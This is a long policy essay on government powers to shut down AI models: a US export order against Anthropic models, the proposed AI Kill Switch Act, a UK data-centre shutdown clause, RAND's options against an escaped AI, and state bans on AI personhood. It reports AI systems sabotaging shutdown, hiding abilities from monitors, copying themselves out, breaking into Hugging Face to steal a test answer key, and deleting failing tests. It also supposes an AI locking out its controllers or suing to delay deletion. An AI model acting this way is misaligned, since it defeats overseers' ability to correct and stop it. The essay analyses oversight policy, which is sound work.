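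Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, and who could decide to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). One of them, Ted Lieu, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

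Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. On that view, a suspension of a few days to check Amazon's report would have been easy to defend, but an open-ended worldwide ban with no published test for lifting it is much harder, even for people who think the government needs the power to shut models down.

### What made the withdrawal possible

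Anthropic cut off its customers within hours of the letter, whereas Petrie's chip licences could take days to run out. This speed was possible because customers reached the models through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners could block them from using, and because Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong.

The department could threaten penalties, but it could not shut the models down itself. A developer that refused to comply could have kept its service running while it argued in court that remote access is not an export, and it might have won. The models played no part in the decision, so the case provides no evidence about a system that tries to keep itself running. The letter also would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy of the weights. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, is one of the models that Anthropic says could reproduce the disputed demonstration, and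 it stayed available throughout the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

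## The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown by order of the US government

The Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Congress had never given officials a specific power to stop a dangerous AI model. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a power in H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would make large AI companies keep a working off-switch and let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order them to use it. Neither official would have a switch, so a shutdown would depend on the company carrying out the order.

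### Which companies and systems it covers

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at the market price of cloud computing in the United States, so a company can't avoid the rule by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. The bill applies only if the company runs the system, or a product that contains it, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

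In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains that many state bills apply only to developers of frontier models, while the federal bill also covers companies that build products on someone else's model. She expects the revenue test to exclude ordinary businesses that only use a tool such as ChatGPT.

The revenue test may also exclude new models. The bill's text is unclear on whether each model counts as a separate technology or all of a company's models count together. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. The bill could have covered it from its release if models count together, but not before 2027 if they count separately. Counting them separately would exempt every new model in the months when people know least about how it behaves.

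CISA could settle such questions by updating the definitions of the companies and systems covered, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' abilities, their relevance to national security and how developers release the weights. But it could not redefine the incidents that justify a shutdown.

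### What $100 million of compute buys

Other rules set their thresholds in operations, so comparing them with this one takes a conversion. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

- $100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours
- 50 million × 3,600 seconds = 1.8 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.8 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

A cluster of 20,000 such chips would reach the threshold in about 104 days. The threshold depends heavily on the rental price, falling to 3.6 × 10^25 operations at $4 an hour and rising to 1.4 × 10^26 at $1.

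Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so some may fall outside the bill. At $2 an hour, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations would cost $125 million and be covered, while one that took 5 × 10^25 would cost about $69 million and not be covered, even if it were just as capable.

The bill doesn't specify what counts as developing a system. If a company spends $70 million on the final training run and $60 million on experiments that led to it, the system qualifies only if CISA counts both.

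Like a compute cap, a fixed dollar figure becomes more lenient over time. If the price of an operation falls by 30 percent a year, $100 million will buy 2.1 × 10^26 operations in three years. If training also becomes six times more efficient each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost under $12 million next year. The law's reach therefore depends heavily on the annual update, and a CISA director who disliked the law could weaken it by leaving the figure unchanged.

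### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would also need to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary had identified as a risk. CISA would have 90 days to turn these requirements into rules.

While writing them, CISA would have to consider a graduated scheme, which the bill describes but doesn't impose. The mildest measures slow the system, restrict access to it or give it less compute. Stronger ones disable a particular ability, suspend the system or shut it down. For example, a company whose agent had started stealing passwords might remove its web access but still let it answer questions. The scheme also includes moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

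None of the required abilities mentions training, so a company might argue that it doesn't need a way to halt a training run. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so CISA would have to decide what a company should do with an agent that is halfway through a bank transfer or controlling machinery.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. The only audit it requires comes after a company reports that it has carried out an order. CISA could require earlier tests in its rules, and it probably should. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN that a kill switch won't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill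 switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

### When the secretary could give the order

The secretary would first have to determine, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
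- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All four exclude events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing.

The secretary cannot order an emergency shutdown on evidence of a risk alone. This power is narrower than the description of the bill given by Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports it. He said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But only one of the four kinds of incident that allow an order requires deaths or damage. If a model hid its abilities from its monitors, the secretary could order a shutdown before it had hurt anyone.

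The bill defines loss of control very broadly. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill lists more serious examples, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them. Companies would have 15 days to report each covered incident. If a model handled 100 million tasks a day and one in a million met the definition, its developer would have to send CISA 100 reports a day. In practice, companies would have to decide for themselves which incidents were worth reporting, and they have an interest in reporting few.

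Any action the secretary ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, and lets the company restore the service if the order was a mistake. But a dangerous model would still exist, and somebody would have to guard it.

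A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company might wait a week for a decision. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Courts can often suspend an agency's order while they review it, and nothing in the bill forbids that. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting it.

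Most violations would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the larger fine would be about 36 percent of a day's revenue, and a company that rich might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. Fines would also be slow to take effect in an emergency, because the secretary couldn't impose one without notice and the chance of a hearing. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a court is considerably riskier than owing a fine.

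### The events that prompted the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the July hack of Hugging Face and the June restriction of Anthropic's models. It isn't clear that the emergency power would have applied to either.

The July incident began in a cybersecurity test, and the bill exempts structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The secretary could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs when they reached Hugging Face. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026) says that the model broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answer key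 to its test, so OpenAI could argue that the model was still taking the test.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was also unreleased. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The text leaves some room to argue otherwise, because it defines a covered system by the compute used to develop it and mentions outside customers only when it defines a covered company, and OpenAI has plenty of customers for its other models. Even if the government eventually won that argument, the dispute could delay a shutdown in an emergency.

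The reporting deadline is also too late for such a case. If a company noticed a four-day incident like July's on the first day and took the full 15 days to report it, the government would hear about it 11 days after it ended. The secretary could act sooner on information from the victim or the press, but the bill doesn't require the company to call for help while the system is still running.

The June case fits even less well, because Fable 5 hadn't gone out of control or caused a disaster. Lieu's office says the bill addresses models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not one of the four kinds of incident it covers. The bill would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so officials could still use them to act before an incident.

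CISA could solve part of this by extending its definitions to models that companies use only internally. Congress would have to amend the testing exemption. A sensible amendment would exempt a test only while the system stayed inside the test environment. Developers could still deliberately provoke bad behaviour, as they must to learn about it, without having to report each result as an emergency.

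### The case for the bill

Supporters point out that no federal law requires a working off-switch. Lieu argues that this matters more as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport. In a statement issued with the bill, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute adds that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

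Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, makes a commercial argument: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. TechTarget reports that companies already ask their AI suppliers for similar powers in contracts, which is some evidence of demand. A law may still be needed, because these contracts protect the customers who sign them but not bystanders such as Hugging Face.

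Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. Support for the principle is strong, but the poll is weaker evidence of how voters would feel if an order switched off a service they used at work.

The best argument for the bill is that it would provide a legal framework for shutdowns. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent framework governs when officials may force a frontier model offline. The bill names the official who decides, lists the grounds, requires a report to Congress and lets the company go to court. This partly answers Klaassen and Frazier, who wanted to know who would order a shutdown and when. The bill is still weak on when, because its definition of loss of control could cover so much.

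### A target for attackers

An off-switch will stop useful AI systems as well as dangerous ones. The Washington Examiner opinion piece argues that the required switches would create new dangers for infrastructure critical to the economy, and that lawmakers should focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

The added danger may be small for models that run on a company's own servers. Their developers can already cut customers off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and an intruder with enough access could do the same. The bill doesn't require companies to let the government shut models down remotely, so nobody could stop every major model by breaking into CISA. Attackers might forge an order, but a company can call the department to verify it.

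The danger would grow if CISA's rules led every company to install the same shutdown software, since a single flaw could then expose all of them. Companies could require two people to approve a shutdown, though this would cause some delay in a real emergency. The opinion piece also describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers. That scenario is a better reason to put the switch where the model can't reach it than to have no switch.

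### Misuse by officials

Other critics fear the government more than hackers. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the bill would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". The bill doesn't go that far, because the secretary could act only if there were a covered incident and would have to choose a proportionate response. But the secretary alone would decide, and the two officials consulted could not veto the decision. The first appeal would also go to the secretary. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $380 million during a week-long appeal, even if a court later ruled in its favour.

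The fear has a recent basis in the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a federal judge found was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Supporters of the bill can cite the same ruling as evidence that courts restrain officials who abuse such powers. But if a court takes weeks to act, its ruling is of limited help to a company whose main product has been offline in the meantime. The bill also exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets and security details, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

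Congress could reduce the risk by making an order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The department could still act quickly, but it couldn't extend a shutdown on its own. A narrower definition of loss of control would also help, because officials who look hard enough will find unintended behavior in almost any model.

### Customers with one supplier

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. The bill takes some account of this disruption. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and the graduated scheme includes a move to backup systems.

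These protections are weaker in an emergency. The explicit duty to consider infrastructure applies to the rules, while an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. Customers would learn of the order after the secretary had issued it. The easiest substitute is an earlier version of the model, but it may have the same fault. Buying from a second supplier helps only if its product runs on a different model, and customers may not know whether it does.

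The disruption is a reason to prepare for shutdowns whether or not the bill passes, since a hospital that can't work without one model is also exposed to power cuts, bankruptcies and cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason to reject the bill, because the alternative in an emergency may be to leave a harmful system running. It also strengthens the case for slowing a system or removing one of its abilities before shutting it down.

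### Copies that no order can recall

The bill applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar channel. It's unclear whether publishing the weights for anyone to download counts as such a channel. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because closed-weight models, whose developers don't release the weights, are the ones already carrying out unauthorised hacks.

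CISA could try to extend the rules to published models, since it must consider how developers release weights. But no developer can recall published copies, so a rule requiring this ability would in effect forbid covered companies from publishing their most expensive models. That policy might be defensible, but it goes much further than requiring an off-switch, and if Congress wants it, Congress should probably enact it openly. An order would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no American staff or assets.

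Within those limits, the bill can still be useful, because many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers. It would be most effective when a closed model misbehaves and its developer hesitates to shut it down, but it would do little about a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

### California's earlier attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but not copies outside the developer's control. The bill covered new models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

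SB 1047 was clearer than H.R. 9917 about training, and it applied regardless of revenue and whether or not a model had reached customers. But it gave no official an emergency power like the secretary's. At the prices assumed above, 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train could qualify under the federal bill but not under California's.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The objection also applies to H.R. 9917, and falling training costs have made it stronger. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) describes Wiener's follow-up bill, which dealt with publishing safety protocols and reporting incidents. It became SB 53,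 which has no shutdown requirement.

### Prospects in Congress

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which convenes on January 3.

The Act looked unlikely to pass in 2026. In September, sources quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) considered a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the only viable option before 2027. The same month, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill on AI shutdown powers, but The News International reports that a single objection from another Republican blocked it.

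Lieu will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post there. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu also plans a broader bill on AI testing and disclosure, with federal standards that states could strengthen. He wants Congress to set general principles and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements may soon need revising. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold and testing exemption are both requirements of this kind, but its present text would let CISA revise only the threshold.

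## The British proposal to shut down data centres in an emergency

British MPs proposed a less targeted emergency power seven weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The American bill applies to individual models, whereas the British proposal would also let a minister shut down the data centre where a model runs. Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 cosponsors, including two Conservatives, tabled it as new clause 12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill updates the country's rules for protecting essential computer systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that ControlAI backed the clause and that the government had not endorsed it.

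Britain treats data centres as critical national infrastructure. In a Commons speech on June 2, Sobel argued that the country still lacked "the sovereign capability to pull the plug" if an AI system launched a dangerous cyberattack or took over British data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

### What the minister could order

The text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in it. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

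1. There is a security or operational compromise in at least one of the computer systems or networks that the bill protects.
2. An AI system running in a data centre caused it or contributed to it, with or without a person directing the system.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. An attack that froze the country's payment systems could therefore qualify even if nobody was likely to die.

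Data centre operators would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure line to the secretary and hold regular emergency exercises, which the American bill doesn't require. Breaking these rules would be an offence. If an operator had broken them or seemed about to, the secretary could send someone to close the premises or turn systems off. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the secretary would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House.

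The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the measures and order compensation. However, the clause offers this remedy only for the enforcement powers, which the secretary would use against operators suspected of breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have no equivalent right. It could seek ordinary judicial review, but courts seldom award damages there, so a cooperative operator might end up worse off than a defiant one. The operator's customers would have no explicit right to compensation either.

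The clause is also narrower than some of its supporters suggest. The secretary could act only after a compromise, and only if the AI system was available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A secret training project would normally meet neither condition, though Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the clause would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The clause also only permits ministers to create the power through later regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could choose not to write them.

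### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated the clause on June 16 as part of a large group of amendments, but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, all on other amendments, before the bill passed its third reading without a vote.

Members of the Lords complained in July that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then tabled their own version of Sobel's clause. Their version would extend the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and punish violations with up to two years in prison (UK Parliament, 2026, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*).

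Their version would also let an unreleased model trigger the power, provided the model ran in a data centre. That would cover a case like the July attack on Hugging Face, if it happened in Britain. But the power to shut down a single AI system would still apply only to widely deployed systems, so the secretary would have to close the whole data centre to stop an unreleased model.

Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Because the clause applies only after a compromise has occurred, it would more often stop an attack from spreading than prevent the first breach.

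The government rejected the idea in September. It said that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if they remained available or were developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed the BBC's reporting. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, says that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the refusal understandable. The report adds that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure they use.

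Ministers still wanted other powers over AI. In early September they were exploring ways to restrict access to systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On October 19 they tabled an amendment that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refused.

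Smith objects that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the amendment, on October 26, and that extra rules could delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. The new powers would partly address the government's own objection because they would apply to developers abroad. Inspections might reveal a dangerous fault before an emergency, but they can't stop a system that is already doing damage.

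### What clause 43 already covers

Clause 43, which predates Sobel's amendment, lets the secretary of state give directions to regulated organisations for national security purposes. Those organisations would include large data centres. The minister Kanishka Narayan told the bill committee that a site's capacity determines whether the bill covers it, and that smaller sites could qualify as critical suppliers to essential services (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). Clause 43 seems to allow an order to disconnect a dangerous AI system, at least when the operator is regulated.

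The government proposed a related power in the Lords, set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). It covers products and services that an organisation buys from others. The secretary could tell an energy company, for example, to stop using a foreign supplier's AI service or to disable equipment, including equipment outside Britain. This would protect the energy company from the service, but the service would keep running for everyone else.

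These powers weaken the case for a separate power to order shutdowns. They are less of a substitute for the preparations in Sobel's clause, because a legal order is of limited use if the operator has never practised carrying it out. Sobel's clause is also more open, since every shutdown order under it would go to Parliament within a week, whereas the secretary could forbid a company to reveal that it had received one of the new supplier directions. In February a minister assured MPs that some part of Parliament could scrutinise even redacted clause 43 directions (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

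The government's drafting is better at limiting how the power is used, though. A supplier direction has to be necessary and proportionate, while Sobel's clause doesn't explicitly require the secretary to choose the narrower shutdown or to consider the data centre's other customers. A sensible compromise would add Sobel's equipment and exercises to the government's powers and keep the government's proportionality test.

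### When a shared data centre goes dark

Suppose one building in London houses a hostile AI system, a hospital's appointment records, a bank's payment software and the service that checks passwords for a council. If the building shuts down, the hospital can't see which patients are due, the bank's customers can't pay, and council staff can't log in even though their own computers work. So shutting down the building could cause the "large-scale disruption" to essential services that the clause is meant to prevent.

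Cutting the mains electricity wouldn't shut down the data centre immediately, because batteries take over while diesel generators start, and the fuel on site may last a day or more. The same equipment that protects the hospital from an ordinary power cut would keep the hostile system running. A shutdown therefore has to disable the backup supply as well, which is one reason to install the controls and train the staff in advance.

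Another difficulty is how quickly to shut down. An orderly shutdown gives databases time to finish saving and customers time to move their work to another site, but it also gives the AI system time to copy itself elsewhere. Operators would do better to cut the AI system's network connection first and its power afterwards, provided they can separate its traffic from the hospital's.

A second site helps only if it has enough spare capacity. If two sites each run at half their capacity, either can take over all the work. If each runs at 80 percent, losing one leaves more than a third of the total work undone. Spreading the work over three sites is cheaper, because each can run at two thirds of capacity and the remaining two can still cover the loss of one.

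Duplicate sites also create a danger, because many companies use software that automatically restarts work at a second site when the first one fails. Unless someone excludes the hostile system, the software may restart it there.

In September 2025, a battery fire in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline at a government data centre that lacked adequate duplicates. Officials also lost a large store of working files that had no outside backup.

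Cyberattacks differ from planned shutdowns, but they offer some evidence of the harm to people. The June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a supplier to London hospitals, delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and more than 1,000 operations, and a patient died, according to an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, recalled that an attack had stopped the retailer Marks & Spencer from selling online for months. The company's half-year profit fell from £390 million to £3 million.

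A shutdown under Sobel's clause might also last much longer than the emergency. The operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening the site. That is reasonable for the AI system, but the hospital and the bank might have to wait for the same investigation. The clause could avoid this by letting unaffected parts of a building restart first.

The secretary might not know who relies on a data centre before ordering it to shut down. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Onwurah's complaint that the government doesn't track how much it depends on Amazon and Microsoft, which together have 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market. Without a list of the essential services at each site, officials would have to guess how much damage a shutdown would do.

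### Putting AI chips on their own switch

Operators could reduce the harm by giving AI chips their own power supply, cooling and network connections, so that staff could shut the chips down while ordinary servers kept running. Specialised AI data centres already separate the two to some extent, because they contain little besides AI chips. Mixed sites would need new wiring and equipment, which are easier to include in a new building than to add to an old one.

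Separation also requires more spare equipment. Suppose a 50-megawatt site uses 30 megawatts for AI chips and 20 for everything else, and each backup generator supplies 10. The site needs six generators if the supply is shared, including one spare, and seven if the chips have a separate supply, because each supply then needs its own spare. The extra generator costs little compared with the chips, but the site also needs more switches, cables and cooling equipment, and longer connections between the chips and the data they use.

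The separation would be imperfect. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would still lose that service. AI agents also run programs and store files on ordinary servers, and a system that had broken into those servers might leave copies of itself or other software there. Stopping the AI chips therefore works best before the system has spread.

Even so, separate switches could make officials more willing to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose closing a whole site would do £500 million of harm, and a suspected attack, if real, would do £50 billion. Suppose also that closure has a one-in-five chance of stopping the attack, because the system may have copies elsewhere. Closing the site is worthwhile only if the attack is more than 5 percent likely to be real. If separate switches reduced the harm of a shutdown to £100 million, the threshold would fall to 1 percent.

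### A system running in many countries

The government's objection is strongest when the system is already running abroad. If 3 percent of its copies run in Britain, closing every British data centre would leave the other 97 percent able to keep attacking British hospitals. It would also shut down computers that the defenders need.

The objection that the system might run elsewhere is weaker when an attack starts in Britain and hasn't spread. If every government refused to prepare for that reason, none could act. But other countries would still need similar powers and a way to use them together. If a system runs in ten countries and each has an independent 80 percent chance of shutting it down in time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 percent.

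Partial success can still help, because closing the largest sites would leave the system with fewer chips. But the gain may be brief. If governments destroy 97 percent of the copies and the rest double in number every day, the system returns to its original size in about five days.

### RAND's last-resort options

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three ways to fight an AI system that had escaped and spread across the internet. He found none of them attractive, because each might fail and could do enormous damage.

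| Option | How it would work | Why it might fail | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | An electromagnetic pulse disables electronics and power grids | Shielded computers and some generators survive | Long power cuts, failures of water and medical care, and a risk of nuclear war |
| A global internet shutdown | Network operators stop carrying traffic between networks | Copies keep running on local machines, and some operators may refuse | Loss of payments, deliveries and communications |
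| Specialised AI tools | Programs hunt the escaped system or occupy the computers it needs | The escaped system may evade or take over the programs | Disrupted computers, and perhaps a second system out of control |

The nuclear option would need many explosions. A bomb that explodes 400 km up has a line of sight to about 15 million square kilometres of the surface, equal to a tenth of the world's land area. Covering all the land would take at least ten bombs, and probably several times that, because the areas would overlap and the electromagnetic pulse varies in strength. An American nuclear test at that height in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Societies now depend far more on electronics, so a worldwide attack of this kind could kill a great many people even if it destroyed the AI system.

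An internet shutdown would do less permanent damage, but no single switch controls the internet. The operators of tens of thousands of networks would have to act at almost the same time, while losing the connections they normally use to coordinate. The AI tools would not need this coordination because they could spread by themselves, but for the same reason, people would need to be very confident that they could stop the tools afterwards.

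Closing one British data centre in the first few minutes of an attack would do little harm compared with any of these. Officials can also prepare for a longer disconnection by giving emergency services independent radio links and having hospitals and water companies practise working offline. These preparations would also help in an ordinary cyberattack, whether or not Parliament adopts the clause.

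## Denying AI systems legal standing, and the moral objections to restraint

AI systems can be restrained by law as well as by physical means such as sealed rooms and off-switches. Some American states have denied them legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have this capacity, so they can own buildings, sign contracts and sue. AI systems are their owners' property, and these states want them to remain so.

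Without legal personhood, an AI agent that earns $50,000 by selling software can't own the money, sue a customer who doesn't pay, or petition a court to stop its owner from deleting it. Denying personhood blocks only lawful routes to power, so an agent willing to break the law could still use a stolen account or pay a person to act as its front.

### What the state laws do

Idaho's personhood ban took effect in July 2022 and was the first in the country, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Companies, cities and other bodies the state already recognised keep their status. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* describes an effort to stop campaigners from protecting animals and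 nature by winning them some of a person's legal rights, so AI was not the main target.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since May 1, 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI systems. The ban also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2024), which seeks legal rights for animals, points out that the statute defines personhood as having any legal rights or duties. Under that definition, Utah's courts couldn't let an AI system enforce a contract. The group has since sued the state, arguing that the statute unconstitutionally takes away judges' power to interpret the law.

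Ohio's House Bill 469, sponsored by Representative Thad Claggett, would go further. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary for legislators, explains that it would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a company or bearing liability. The ban on leading a company addresses a gap in Idaho's and Utah's laws, which don't mention companies in which an AI system makes every decision. Such a company could own property and sign contracts.

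The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", meaning unable to feel. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause barring anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware, and reports finding nothing comparable in Ohio or federal law. A legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine has experiences, though it can decide legal questions such as who may own a house.

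Ohio's House Bill 469 had committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives lists it as still in the Technology and Innovation Committee. It will expire with the current legislature if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026.

### The case for the bans

Claggett is mainly concerned with who takes the blame. He told News From The States that courts must hold the responsible human to account, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". For example, a company could give its AI agent a separate legal identity and $10,000, and the agent could then do $10 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 0.1% of their losses, and the company that profited from the agent pays nothing more.

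Pope Leo XIV raised a similar worry with a group of AI scientists, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Claggett also distinguishes humans from machines on religious grounds, because God made humans, but not machines, in his own image, though the warning about responsibility doesn't depend on that belief.

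The Idaho Freedom Foundation defends Idaho's law as protecting property rights, including the right to own and control technology. The law also matters for safety, because an AI system that could sue might persuade a judge to delay its shutdown while the court considered the case, and a few days could be too long.

The argument about blame is a strong reason not to let an AI system take a human defendant's place, but a weaker reason to deny it all rights. Companies create the same difficulty, since owners usually aren't liable for a company's debts. Lawmakers have responded with insurance requirements and rules that let courts hold the people behind a sham company liable. A state could likewise let an AI system enforce a contract and still make its developer pay for any harm the system did.

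### Why a system with nothing to lose might fight

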